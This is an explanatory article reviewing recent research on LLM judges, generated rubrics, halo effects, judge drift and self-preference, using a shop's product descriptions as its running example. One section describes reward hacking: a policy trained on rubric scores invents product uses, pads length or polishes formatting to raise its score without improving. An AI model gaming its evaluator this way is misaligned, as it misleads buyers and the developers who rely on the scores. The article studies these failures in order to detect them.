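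The researchers found the plateau at about 80 labels by training the method on sets of 5 to 160 simplified sentences, and up to 640 chatbot answers and code edits. With fewer than 80, results were worse mainly because the regression varied so much between samples. The plateau may be a limit of this method, since a larger model trained on thousands of labels could keep improving. They couldn't test for a plateau on the product descriptions or travel plans because neither dataset has enough labels.

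### Damaged and reworded outputs

A measure should fall when an output gets worse and stay about the same when only the wording changes. Ryan and colleagues call these properties *sensitivity* and *stability*. To test them, a language model first thinks of ways to make outputs worse on the rated quality and applies them. It also rewrites outputs in ways that should leave the quality unchanged, for example by reordering sentences or using synonyms. Then:

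sensitivity = share of damaged outputs that score lower than the original

stability = 1 − average of |original score − reworded score|

Suppose a description of a flask scores 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a version that omits the flask's concrete uses scores 0.60, the lower score counts toward sensitivity. If a version reworded with synonyms scores 0.75, the 0.05 difference slightly lowers stability. Both measures are needed, because a judge that gives every description 0.80 has a perfect stability of 1 but a sensitivity of 0.

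Sensitivity ranged from 81.0% to 97.8% on the three datasets tested, compared with 50% for random scores, and stability was also better than random. As a check, a colleague from outside the project rated 150 sentence simplifications. These ratings had a sensitivity of 0.83 and a stability of 0.80, so a human reader could see most of the damage.

Detecting deliberate damage is much easier than ranking real outputs. The system detects damage more than 80% of the time, but its tau is only 0.3 to 0.4 on ordinary outputs, where the differences are smaller and unplanned. A language model also produced the damage, and another language model may be especially good at detecting it. Simpler language-model judges did well on these tests too, so the results are weak evidence that naming and weighting axes is worth the extra work.

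### When the judge changes

Measures are partly specific to the judge. Ryan and colleagues found that creating measures with one model and running them with another reduced performance, although they don't say by how much. They recommend running the whole method again when a better model comes out. The shop therefore needs to keep its labeled descriptions, because the list of axes alone isn't enough to rebuild the measure.

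Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient judge's average score was 219 points above the harshest one's. All five changes of model version in the study also shifted the average score, and moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 133 points.

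A constant shift in the judge's scores doesn't affect tau, because the ranking stays the same. But it matters if the shop publishes every description with a concreteness score of 4 or more, since a harsher judge would reject many more descriptions and make it look as if the copywriting model had got worse. A simple precaution is to have the old and new judges score the same set of texts. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the smallest shift needed about 100.

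Having the same judge score an essay repeatedly doesn't solve this. Most judges were already consistent after one score per essay. Averaging three scores made them more consistent but left their bias in place. On three of four sets of English essays, even the best judge's scores were further from a trained rater's than a second trained rater's were.

### Several scores, one impression

A judge may also form one overall impression of a description and score every axis by it. A well-written flask description would then score high on concreteness, formatting and its call to action, even if the call to action is weak. Psychologists call this the *halo effect* and have documented it in human raters since at least 1920.

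High correlations between scores can have causes other than a halo effect. In *The Single-File Test*, Cabezas Palacios (2026) scored 68 small web applications himself on how well they followed the prompt, how well they worked and how good they looked. A single underlying dimension accounted for 92.8% of the variation in the three scores. As he notes, this could be a halo effect, an overlap between the criteria, or a real tendency for good applications to be good in every way. For example, an application that doesn't load will score badly on all three criteria.

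Sunkavalli tries to separate these explanations. The ENEM judges gave each essay five scores, for different writing skills, in a single response. The average correlation between raw scores for different skills ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across judges. A statistical model then predicted each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's harshness and the difficulty of the skill. If a judge scores an essay higher than predicted on both grammar and argument, that suggests the judge's own overall impression of the essay raised both scores. The deviations from the predicted scores had an average correlation of 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

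It is unclear whether the halo effect is stronger in judges than in people. A planned comparison suggested that it was at least as strong in judges as in trained raters, but those raters had scored different essays. When judges and two human raters scored the same English essays on the same traits, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone rater. The measure is also fragile, since the same people's values ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and from 0.36 to 0.59 in another that included the judges. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved.

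Scoring each skill in a separate call reduced the median from 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheaper models, and five of the six improved. This was an exploratory test on student essays, so the size of the effect could be quite different for product descriptions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses one criterion per call for its main results, citing the risk of a halo, and the judge prompt in *AutoMetrics* likewise contains only one measure. Separate scoring takes five calls per description instead of one.

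Separate calls can't remove the overlap completely, because the judge still reads the whole description each time and can form the same impression. If scores on the five axes correlate at 0.6 on average, averaging them reduces random error only as much as averaging about 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5 independent scores would. The combined score might still predict the thumbs well, but its weights would be weak evidence of which property people cared about.

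The shop can check whether its three judges measure different things by editing one property at a time. For example, it could take 20 descriptions, replace each strong call to action with a vague one, and leave everything else alone. The call-to-action score should fall. If the concreteness and formatting scores fall nearly as much, the three judges are mostly measuring the same thing.

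## Criteria for a single prompt, and their use in training

The axes so far apply to every product the shop sells, so none can refer to something that matters for only one product. Suppose the shop starts selling iron tablets, and its copywriting model writes two descriptions of them. Description A gives the tablets' size, color and flavor, and suggests taking one with orange juice before a night shift. Description B has less detail but tells buyers not to take more than one tablet a day.

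Output A scores higher than output B on a shared axis such as "Specific", but the team prefers B because it gives the dose limit. "States the dose limit" is a prompt-level criterion, meaning it applies only to outputs for this one prompt, and it would make no sense for a prompt about a flask.

Prompt-level criteria are harder to test than shared axes. The team can test "Specific" on held-out descriptions of other products, but it can test "States the dose limit" only on descriptions of the tablets, and it may have only two of those descriptions. Researchers therefore either test a criterion on the same pair that produced it, or train a model to write criteria and test that model on new prompts.

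### Contrasting responses, then filtering

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, built a large collection of prompts with a rubric for each. A language model reads a prompt and its responses, ranked from best to worst, and then works in three steps:

1. Extract the explicit requirements in the prompt, such as a length limit. These become *hard rules*.
2. List the specific differences that make the better responses better.
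3. Turn each difference into a general *principle* that would apply to any topic.

Under the instructions for the last step, a principle is invalid if it mentions concrete facts, names or topics. "States the dose limit" could therefore be kept only as a hard rule, and only if the shop's prompt asked for the limit. Otherwise it would have to be reworded as something like "includes the information a reader needs to act safely", which a judge might not connect with the dose. The ban stops the model from simply describing the winning response, but it also removes much of the detail that makes prompt-level criteria useful.

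A *label-consistency filter* then checks each rubric. A model judges every pair of responses to the prompt again, this time with the rubric in front of it:

accuracy of the rubric = pairs where the verdict matches the label / all pairs

The rubric passes if its accuracy is at least 0.5, and the system keeps only the pairs that the model judged correctly. Two responses form only one pair, so the model must judge it correctly for the rubric to pass. Four responses form six pairs, and three correct verdicts are enough, which random guessing would achieve about two times in three.

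The filter removes many rubrics that favor the wrong response, but it can't detect rubrics that have no effect. If a model would choose the preferred response 80% of the time without a rubric, a rubric that it ignores also passes 80% of the time. For the science and medical prompts, the labels come from two reward models' rankings rather than human judgements, so a rubric that passes there reproduces those models' preferences.

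Liu, Xu and colleagues used the filtered data to train two small models based on Qwen3-8B. One writes a rubric after reading only the prompt, and the other uses the rubric to choose between two responses. Together they chose correctly 70.1% of the time on average across the benchmarks, compared with 61.7% for the best competitor of similar size. Without this training, Qwen3-8B reached 57.7% when it wrote its own rubrics and judged with them.

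Liu, Xu and colleagues credit this 12.4-point gain to the contrast and the filter. But the training also taught a small model to imitate larger ones, and none of their comparisons isolates the effect of either the contrast or the filter. A comparison between larger models is better evidence of whether rubrics help. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite averaged 64.9% when it judged directly and 71.3% when it used rubrics written by GPT-4.1-Mini. Its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5% on a test of precise instructions but fell from 89.6% to 79.6% on ordinary chat. This suggests that rubrics help most when a prompt contains requirements that a judge can check and might otherwise overlook.

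### Profiling each response first

Rubrics written in one step tend to be long. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that most examples in existing rubric data had at least seven criteria. When they deleted some criteria at random and retrained a judge, its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points.

The CDRRM method adds a step before the contrast. A language model first *profiles* each response separately. It picks the relevant dimensions from a list that includes factual accuracy, safety and conciseness, and records whether the response passes or fails on each. Every finding must quote the response and point to a requirement in the prompt. For Description A, a finding might be "Safety: fail, severity 3. Gives no dose limit, although the prompt asks for the manufacturer's warnings".

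The model then compares the two profiles and writes the fewest rules that distinguish the responses. A label-consistency filter checks these rules, as in OpenRubrics. The researchers used a large model, Qwen3-235B, to produce 3,000 rubrics this way, and trained Qwen3-8B to write similar ones.

They tested the rubrics on three benchmarks made up of responses with known preferences. The judge was Qwen3-8B without any further training.

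| Criteria given to the judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 74.7% | 74.9% | 76.4% |
| Rubric written in one step | 86.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Rubric written from profiles | 90.4% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

Profiling accounts for 6.8 of the 9.4 points gained. It helps most on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge detects small errors and avoids favoring a response for its attractive formatting. In one example, the judge without a rubric preferred a long, well-formatted summary that broke off mid-sentence. The generated rubric required a complete summary, and with it the judge chose the shorter response.

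However, the baseline may be too low. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) reports that the same model scores 89.1% on RewardBench and 80.1% on RM-Bench without rubrics. Against those scores, CDRRM's advantage shrinks to 1.3 and 6.0 points. The two teams used different prompts, and CDRRM's judge template switches off the model's reasoning mode, which may explain some of the difference between the baselines.

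A more basic limitation is that CDRRM's rubric writer reads both responses before it writes the rules, so it can do most of the judging itself and write its conclusion into the rubric. For a geometry problem, one rule required the final answer to be 1 + √2, so the writer had to know the solution. This approach is fine for explaining a choice between two existing responses but awkward for scoring thousands of new ones, because each pair gets its own rules and nothing guarantees that a description meets the same standard in every comparison.

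### Choosing from a shared bank

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares criteria written by models with criteria written by people. It uses RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs chosen to be difficult, in which superficial features often mislead judges. People wrote a rubric for each prompt. The open model GPT-OSS-120B chose correctly 83.1% of the time with these human rubrics, 59.0% with rubrics it had written itself from the prompt, and 55.2% with none. The more recent GPT-5.4 did no better with its own rubrics (60.3%) than without them (61.1%).

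Sun and colleagues argue that models describe good responses in general, with criteria such as clarity and completeness, which both responses in a close pair usually meet. Their method instead looks for criteria that separate close pairs. It builds a bank of about 1,000 criteria and selects a few for each prompt:

1. *Propose.* A model reads preference pairs and names criteria that the better response meets more fully than the worse one. The system merges near-duplicates.
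2. *Fit.* A small network learns which criteria to select from the words in a prompt, and each criterion gets an overall weight.
3. *Find the hard pairs.* The system collects pairs that it ranks wrongly or only narrowly right. For each one, a model writes a new response that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one.
4. *Renew.* The model proposes criteria for these hard cases, and the system drops criteria that are redundant or rarely useful.

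The system fits the bank three times and renews it between fits. To compare two responses, it adds up their scores on the selected criteria:

*F* = sum of α × *w* × *z*

Here α is how strongly the prompt selects a criterion, *w* is the criterion's weight, and *z* is the judge's comparison. If one response passes and the other fails, that contributes 1 or −1 to *z*, and the judge's view of which is better adds or subtracts 0.25.

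For the iron tablets, suppose the network selects "Includes important safety limits" with α = 0.6 and *w* = 2. Description B passes and A fails, so *z* = 1.25 in B's favor. The network also selects "Gives precise details" with α = 0.4 and *w* = 1. Both descriptions pass, but A does better, so *z* = −0.25. Then *F* = 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4, and B wins.

This system scored 82.8% on RubricBench, only 0.3 points below the human rubrics. Removing parts of it had these effects:

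| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 82.8% |
| Ask what makes a response good, without contrasting pairs | 73.5% |
| Renew from all pairs, not just the hard ones | 77.6% |
| No newly written worse responses | 79.0% |
| Same criteria, all weighted equally | 64.3% |

The 9.3-point drop without the contrast is the clearest evidence in these studies that comparing good and bad outputs produces better criteria. The weights matter even more, unlike in *AutoMetrics*, where the final weights were often nearly equal.

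It is less clear whether the criteria need to suit the prompt closely. The bank has 159 criteria about code, but they account for only 32 of some 45,700 selections on RubricBench. (That count may include an earlier stage, since it averages about 40 selections per pair and the system uses six criteria at a time.) The system was still right on 83.4% of the coding pairs, so it must have relied mainly on broader criteria. With a single criterion per prompt, accuracy was 81.5%. Since the benchmark favors pairs with misleading surface features, a few criteria that counter those features could explain much of the accuracy.

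The results on other benchmarks fit this explanation. Across the categories of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.2% with the bank, 87.0% without any criteria and 78.5% with its own rubrics.

The shared bank nearly matched the human rubrics on accuracy, but the two sets of criteria led to different verdicts on 26.8% of the RubricBench pairs. When a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, the bank favored a neat list of suggestions over the rewritten text, because it had no criterion for whether a response had done the task. On safety questions, the human rubrics were 92.5% accurate and the bank was 83.8% accurate. A shared bank is likely to miss rare but important requirements such as "States the dose limit".

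### When a rubric misleads the judge

A bad rubric can be worse than none. Kawabata and Sugawara sampled five rubrics for each pair in the hardest part of RM-Bench and had GPT-5 rate their quality from 1 to 5. They took 300 pairs with at least one good rubric (rated 4 or 5) and one poor one (rated 1 or 2), and gave these rubrics to judges built on two small models.

| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
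|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The poor rubrics lowered accuracy by about 11 points, so the judges were following criteria they should have ignored. GPT-5's ratings depended partly on whether a rubric distinguished the preferred response from the rejected one, which makes some of the gap unsurprising. A team without labels couldn't sort its rubrics this way.

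For the iron tablets, a misleading rubric might include the criteria "Gives precise physical details" and "Suggests when to take the product". Both sound reasonable but favor Description A. A judge that would have noticed the missing dose limit without a rubric might overlook it when given one.

C2, the method that Kawabata and Sugawara propose, measures how each rubric changes the judge's confidence. Let *p* be the probability that the judge assigns to the correct response. The margin is:

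*m* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The margin is positive when the judge favors the correct response. A rubric is *helpful* if it raises the margin and the judge ends up favoring the correct response, and *misleading* if it lowers the margin and the judge ends up favoring the wrong one.

Suppose that without a rubric, the judge gives Description B a 60% chance of being better (*m* = 0.41). "Includes safety limits" raises the chance to 80% (*m* = 1.39) and is helpful. "Gives precise physical details" lowers it to 30% (*m* = −0.85) and is misleading. "Is well written" lowers it to 55% (*m* = 0.20) and is neither helpful nor misleading. The filter in OpenRubrics would keep "Is well written" because the verdict is still correct, even though the rubric made the judge less certain.

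C2 samples 16 rubrics per pair and keeps the most helpful and the most misleading. It trains one model to write rubrics like the helpful ones, and trains the judge to classify a rubric as helpful or misleading before using it. If the judge classifies a rubric as misleading, it decides again without one.

A Qwen3-8B judge trained to reason about preferences averaged 74.7% accuracy across four benchmarks. Adding rubrics it wrote itself raised this to 75.6%, and C2 reached 78.5%. For the weaker Tulu3-8B, self-written rubrics reduced accuracy from 55.0% to 52.8%, while C2 increased it to 58.3%.

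Because the judge can reject rubrics, poor ones affect it less. When the share of poor rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary Qwen judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell from 76% to 70%. Training on misleading examples was the most important part of the method. Without it, average accuracy on three of the benchmarks dropped from 83.5% to 80.7% for Qwen and from 64.5% to 60.9% for Tulu.

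C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as one ordinary judgement. To check whether this extra computation explained the gain, Kawabata and Sugawara let the ordinary judge vote repeatedly with the same total budget. C2 still scored about two to three points higher on RewardBench.

### From scoring outputs to changing the model

A criterion that can score outputs can also be used to train the model that produces them, which is called the *policy* during training. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, developers generate several responses to each prompt and have a judge pick a better and a worse one. They then train the policy to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

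Liu, Xu and colleagues used their rubric-based judge to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this way. The model's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 77.3 to 79.5, compared with 78.6 for a checklist-based method. Its score on HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, rose from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.7 for the best alternative judge.

Kawabata and Sugawara found larger gains for a weaker policy. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model compares a policy's answers with those of a reference model. Tulu3-8B's length-corrected win rate was 12.8% before training, 19.0% after training with an ordinary judge and 25.0% after training with C2. Qwen3-8B's win rates were 37.4%, 38.2% and 40.9%.

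In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan and colleagues tested whether axes proposed from examples could replace a *verifiable reward*, a score from a program that checks whether the task was done correctly. They optimized an airline customer-service agent on 25 tasks and tested it on 25 others. The agent scored 0.60 before optimization, 0.72 ± 0.06 after optimization with the proposed axes, and 0.68 ± 0.11 after optimization with the verifiable reward.

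The proposed measures' average is higher by 0.04, or one task in 25, which is too small a difference to show that they are better. Their range, 0.66 to 0.78, lies within the verifiable reward's range, 0.57 to 0.79. If the two uncertainties are independent, the difference could be anywhere from about −0.09 to +0.17. So the experiment found no evidence that the proposed measures were worse, but they could still be worse by two tasks in 25.

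Reliably detecting a true difference between 0.68 and 0.72 would take roughly 2,000 test tasks for each version of the agent, or somewhat fewer if both versions did the same tasks. Even the improvement from 0.60 to 0.72 is a difference of only three tasks. The result is still encouraging, because many jobs have no program that can check the answer, and teams doing those jobs could use proposed measures instead.

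### Satisfying the criteria without improving

Training shifts the policy toward outputs that the judge scores higher, and these may earn their scores in ways that were rare in the policy's earlier outputs. This problem doesn't arise when a judge only scores existing outputs.

Suppose the shop trains its copywriting model on one fixed criterion, "Names at least one situation in which a buyer would use the product". The results could look like this:

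| Of 100 descriptions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Name a situation | 30 | 100 |
| Name one that the product details support | 27 | 40 |
| Name an invented one | 3 | 60 |

The score rises from 30% to 100%, but the number of useful descriptions rises only from 27 to 40, and 60 now mislead buyers. Before training, 90% of the descriptions that met the criterion were accurate, so it was a good guide. It would have passed every test on held-out data because the held-out descriptions came from the untrained model.

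This can happen without the policy understanding the criterion or intending to cheat. Inventing a situation is easier than finding one in the manufacturer's details, and if the judge can't tell the difference, training rewards both equally. A more precise criterion helps, but the policy may meet it with text that has a flaw the criterion doesn't cover. If the shop requires the correct limit of one tablet a day, the policy could put it at the end of a long paragraph, where few buyers will read it.

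Sun and colleagues' bank has a weakness of this kind. Of its 159 criteria about code, 118 concern format, such as whether the code appears in a properly marked block. They found that well-formatted code that doesn't work can be rated above less tidy code that works. They didn't train a policy with the bank, but a policy trained on it could learn to improve its formatting first.

Writing longer answers is another common shortcut to a higher score, and the OpenRubrics results are mixed on whether its policy took it. On AlpacaEval, the trained policy's win rate rose by 13.5 points, but by only 5.1 after a correction for length, which suggests that longer answers explain much of the gain. On Arena-Hard, a similar test, the win rate rose by 1.6 points before a correction for style and by 10.3 after, a result that longer answers or better formatting can't easily explain.

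DPO also gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the judge when developers generate and compare all the responses before training starts. In online reinforcement learning, the judge scores new responses throughout training, so the policy can find a weakness in the judge and exploit it more and more. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested their rubrics mainly offline and leave open how the rubrics affect online training.

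### Writing new criteria during training

If fixed criteria become less reliable as the policy changes, one remedy is to keep adding new ones. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) presents OnlineRubrics, which does this during reinforcement learning. For each prompt, a language model compares responses from the current policy with those from a control model, such as an earlier version of the policy. It turns differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover into new criteria, which then count toward the reward.

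In the shop example, the original rubric might reward any concrete situation. After some training, the comparison could show that the current model's description includes the claim that the flask "survives a fall from a cliff", while the control model's does not. The system could then add the criterion "Makes only claims that the product details support", and the policy would start to lose points for the invented claim.

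In its best result, OnlineRubrics improved on training with fixed rubrics by 8%. The tests included AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Style alone would be unlikely to explain an improvement on GPQA, because its questions have definite answers. But higher benchmark scores don't directly show how much gaming the new criteria prevented, since the criteria might have helped by making the original rubrics more complete.

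The evidence from 2026 on renewing criteria is encouraging but indirect. *Support Vector Rubrics* fitted its bank to new, deliberately difficult responses and drew new criteria from them. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points without those responses, which shows that looking for current failures can reveal criteria that the original pairs missed. However, the model that wrote the difficult responses wasn't trained to exploit the bank. By the third round, the system had found only seven more hard cases than in the second, whereas a policy in training could keep producing new kinds of failure.

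Updating the rubric writer and the judge together doesn't guarantee good criteria either. Rubric-ARM, another 2026 method, trains the two in alternation with reinforcement learning. When Sun and colleagues tested it on RubricBench, it chose the better response only 48.6% of the time, slightly below guessing. With the much larger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it reached 52.0%. However, Sun and colleagues developed a competing method, and they tested Rubric-ARM on one difficult benchmark without using it to train a policy.

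Like other comparisons of pairs, renewal can also miss flaws that the current and control models share, as well as false claims that the proposer doesn't recognize. The shop could check for both problems by having its team grade a fresh sample of descriptions at several points during training, without seeing the rubric scores. If the rubric scores keep rising while the team's grades stay flat, the model is probably learning to satisfy the criteria rather than to write better descriptions.

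## Whether the axes express the judge's preferences

A policy can learn to satisfy a judge without improving, but a judge's preferences can also shape the criteria before training starts. In most of the methods described so far, one language model names the axes, and the same model or a similar one scores outputs on them. If that model tends to favor long, confident text, it may propose axes that reward length and confidence under names such as "thoroughness" and "clarity". Scores on those axes would then reflect which outputs the model prefers.

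### The circularity argument

The worry rests on three premises:

1. *Proposing.* The proposer can name only the differences it notices, and it probably notices some kinds more easily than others.
2. *Scoring.* The judge scores each axis by its own reading of the name and description, which may not be the team's reading.
3. *Selection.* The team keeps the axes whose scores fit the labels, but a good fit doesn't show what the judge was responding to.

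If all three hold, the remaining criteria could be the judge's own preferences where these happen to match people's. Such criteria would pass every test on similar outputs but could fail on different ones.

Suppose manufacturers give the shop detailed information about some products and almost none about others. When the copywriting model has plenty of information, it writes long, accurate descriptions. When it has little, it writes short ones and guesses. The team likes the accurate descriptions. The proposer can't check accuracy, but it notices that the liked descriptions are fuller, so it proposes "Thoroughness". The judge then scores thoroughness mostly by length:

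| Description | Judge's score for thoroughness | Team's thumb |
|---|---|---|
| Long and accurate | 5 | Up |
| Short and inaccurate | 2 | Down |
| Long and inaccurate | 5 | Down |
| Short and accurate | 2 | Up |

All 80 graded descriptions belong to the first two rows, so "Thoroughness" perfectly separates the liked descriptions from the disliked ones, even on held-out data. Later, the shop asks for at least 200 words about every product. The model pads the descriptions of poorly documented products with invented details, and the judge gives these descriptions top marks.

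When an axis named "Thoroughness" actually tracks length, the name makes this confounding harder to notice because it suggests that the judge is already checking that the important information is there. If the axis were called "Length", someone on the team would probably ask whether length was what they wanted.

Dunlap and colleagues mention a similar case, in which users seem to prefer a model because it is engaging but actually prefer it because it is accurate, and accurate answers happen to come across as engaging. They also give an example of a judge, GPT-4o-mini, failing to score what an axis describes. Two models were asked which way the parabola *x* = *ay*² opens when *a* is negative. One correctly answered "left" and the other answered "down". GPT-4o-mini chose "down" when judging the answers on technical accuracy.

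### What the labels can rule out

Because the thumbs came from people, checking the axes against them can filter out preferences that only the judge holds. Suppose the judge favors sensory language and the team doesn't care about it. Scores for sensory language then won't predict the thumbs on held-out descriptions, and the team will drop the axis. The judge's preference can remain only if people share it or if it correlates with something they want.

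An experiment with *Inverse Constitutional AI* supports this reply. Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in a set of preference data, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels on 66% of pairs when it used principles that had passed the method's tests. When it used untested principles drawn at random from the same candidates, agreement fell to 41%, worse than guessing. Comparing candidates with the labels was therefore responsible for much of the success in overcoming the model's usual preferences.

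However, selection can't add an axis that nobody proposed. If false claims about allergies aren't on the list, collecting more thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings won't add them.

Selection also can't distinguish between two readings of an axis that fit the same labels, as length and accuracy do in the table's first two rows. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that quite different sets of principles can explain the same choices equally well, so a good fit doesn't show that people used those principles.

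Some selection rules also favor the judge's preferences. *AutoMetrics* discards a generated measure when people dislike what the judge rates highly, and the label-consistency filter in OpenRubrics can pass a rubric that has no effect.

### What a proposer overlooks

Two hundred people reported differences between human answers and GPT-3.5's. *VibeCheck*'s GPT-4o proposer missed two of them: GPT-3.5 may make up facts, and it keeps strictly to the question. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT models have trouble noticing these differences.

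The second miss is doubtful because the full list of axes from this comparison includes "Contextual Information", which runs from focusing strictly on the topic to adding irrelevant context and discussion. That is close to what the people reported, although the paper's summary table counts it as missing.

The missing axis about made-up facts is more serious, but it isn't clear that a weakness specific to GPT models caused it. The people each read between 100 and 200 sets of answers, while the proposer read 40 pairs per round. The people also reported that GPT-3.5 made things up only in some cases, so the proposer may have seen few examples. A proposer from another company would face the same difficulty unless it could look up the facts.

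Findeis and colleagues test more directly whether a proposer avoids proposing unfamiliar preferences. They built small datasets from known rules. One set of rules followed the conventional preferences for true, helpful and polite answers, and another reversed them. By default, their method uses several prompts that encourage the proposer to suggest both positive and negative principles. They also tried a single neutral prompt with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

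| Rules behind the labels | Several prompts | One neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 92% | 89% |
| Arbitrary (cats over dogs, for example) | 87% | 82% |
| Conventional rules reversed | 84% | 63% |

(The figures are the share of labels that the model reproduced with the resulting principles.)

The neutral prompt hurt results most where the rules went against the model's usual preferences. This suggests that a proposer may need prompting to propose that people preferred the ruder answer. But the 63% is an average over six runs that varied widely (± 31 points). On the larger dataset with reversed labels, GPT-4o dropped only from 66.4% to 65.9%, so the problem may be confined to weaker models. The shop can easily avoid it anyway by also asking what the *disliked* descriptions do well.

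Different people's labels can also lead the same proposer to different principles. PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 models, records where its annotators were born. One group favored the model Mistral-7b unusually strongly, and another unusually disliked Llama-2-7b. GPT-4o derived principles from each group's choices, favoring concise answers for the first group and, in many runs, more detailed answers for the second. Each set of principles reproduced its own group's choices better than the other group's did. Findeis and colleagues had only 30 and 80 pairs and held none back for testing, so the exact degree of fit is unreliable. Still, a proposer that only listed its own preferences would have produced similar principles for both groups.

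But length is an easy difference to notice, and a model can predict people's choices without looking at examples, as GPT-4o did with its ready-made list of ten axes for Chatbot Arena. An axis that predicts the thumbs ratings may therefore come from the proposer's general knowledge of what people like. That isn't a fault in itself, but good predictions can't show that the proposer learned anything from the shop's two piles.

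### Reversing the labels

Ordinary preference data are a weak test of circularity because current models already agree with most of the labels. On the original labels, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without the principles as with them, so the principles might have described people's preferences well or had no effect.

Reversing the labels can show whether a judge follows the principles it is given or its own preferences. Findeis and colleagues used the AlpacaEval dataset, in which four people had judged each of 648 pairs. For each of six runs, they drew 65 pairs to derive principles from and another 65 to test them on. They then reversed the majority's choice on every pair. A judge that ignores the principles and follows its own preferences should do badly on the reversed test pairs.

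GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without principles and 66% with them. In a repeat of the test with all 648 pairs, half of them used for testing, agreement rose from 34% to 61%.

GPT-4o could propose principles contrary to its usual preferences and follow them on new pairs, but simply reversing its ordinary choices would have matched more of the labels (73%, or 66% in the larger test). The principles may have worked partly by prompting the judge to pick the worse answer in general. Findeis and colleagues similarly suggest that a few contrary principles may bring out an "opposite persona" that also reverses the model's choices on matters the principles don't cover. A test that reverses every label therefore shows that a judge can depart from its preferences, but not that it has understood any particular axis.

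GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed labels. It used the same principles, which GPT-4o had written, so the failure was in applying the principles rather than proposing them. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku could use a list written by GPT-4o, but less successfully than GPT-4o did. GPT-3.5-Turbo had done well on the small dataset with reversed rules, where the texts were written to make each rule obvious. A judge may follow an unfamiliar criterion in clear cases but return to its usual preferences in harder ones.

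These models are all from 2024 or earlier, and a current judge would probably follow contrary instructions more reliably. The gap between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o is a good reason to run the test on the judge the shop uses, because one model's result is weak evidence about another's.

### When a judge scores its own outputs

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs, or those of its model family, too favorably. Using yes-or-no criteria should reduce it, since a judge has less freedom when checking whether a text contains a comma than when deciding which text is better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using 12 models from five families. Each model both wrote outputs and judged them.

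Two of their three datasets have objective criteria that a program can check. IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". From LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the researchers took 177 problems and turned 5,685 tests of the code into criteria. They then looked only at criteria that an output had failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

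If a judge wrongly passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of those by unrelated models, the ratio is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient with everyone gets 1. Here are the ratios for half of the judges, with 95% intervals:

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
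| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) | 1.54 (1.38–1.73) | 1.16 (1.14–1.17) |

On the programming problems, eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two had ratios clearly above 1.

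GPT-5's ratio of 20 is large partly because it made so few mistakes about other models' code. No judge can pass more than 100% of its own failures, so GPT-5 must have wrongly passed at most 5% of the failures by unrelated models. It was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

A strong programmer's remaining errors might also be harder for anyone to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping outputs by how often all 12 judges scored them correctly. Among the hardest outputs, GPT-5's ratio was still about 14, but GPT-oss-120B's fell from 6 to 1.1, which is consistent with no self-preference. Difficulty could therefore explain some of the effect for GPT-oss-120B but not for GPT-5.

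Even GPT-5's result could occur without favoritism, because a model that misinterprets a problem when it writes code may misinterpret it in the same way when it judges the code. The cause hardly matters to the shop. If the copywriting model wrongly describes a flask as dishwasher-safe, a judge from the same family is a poor choice for catching the error.

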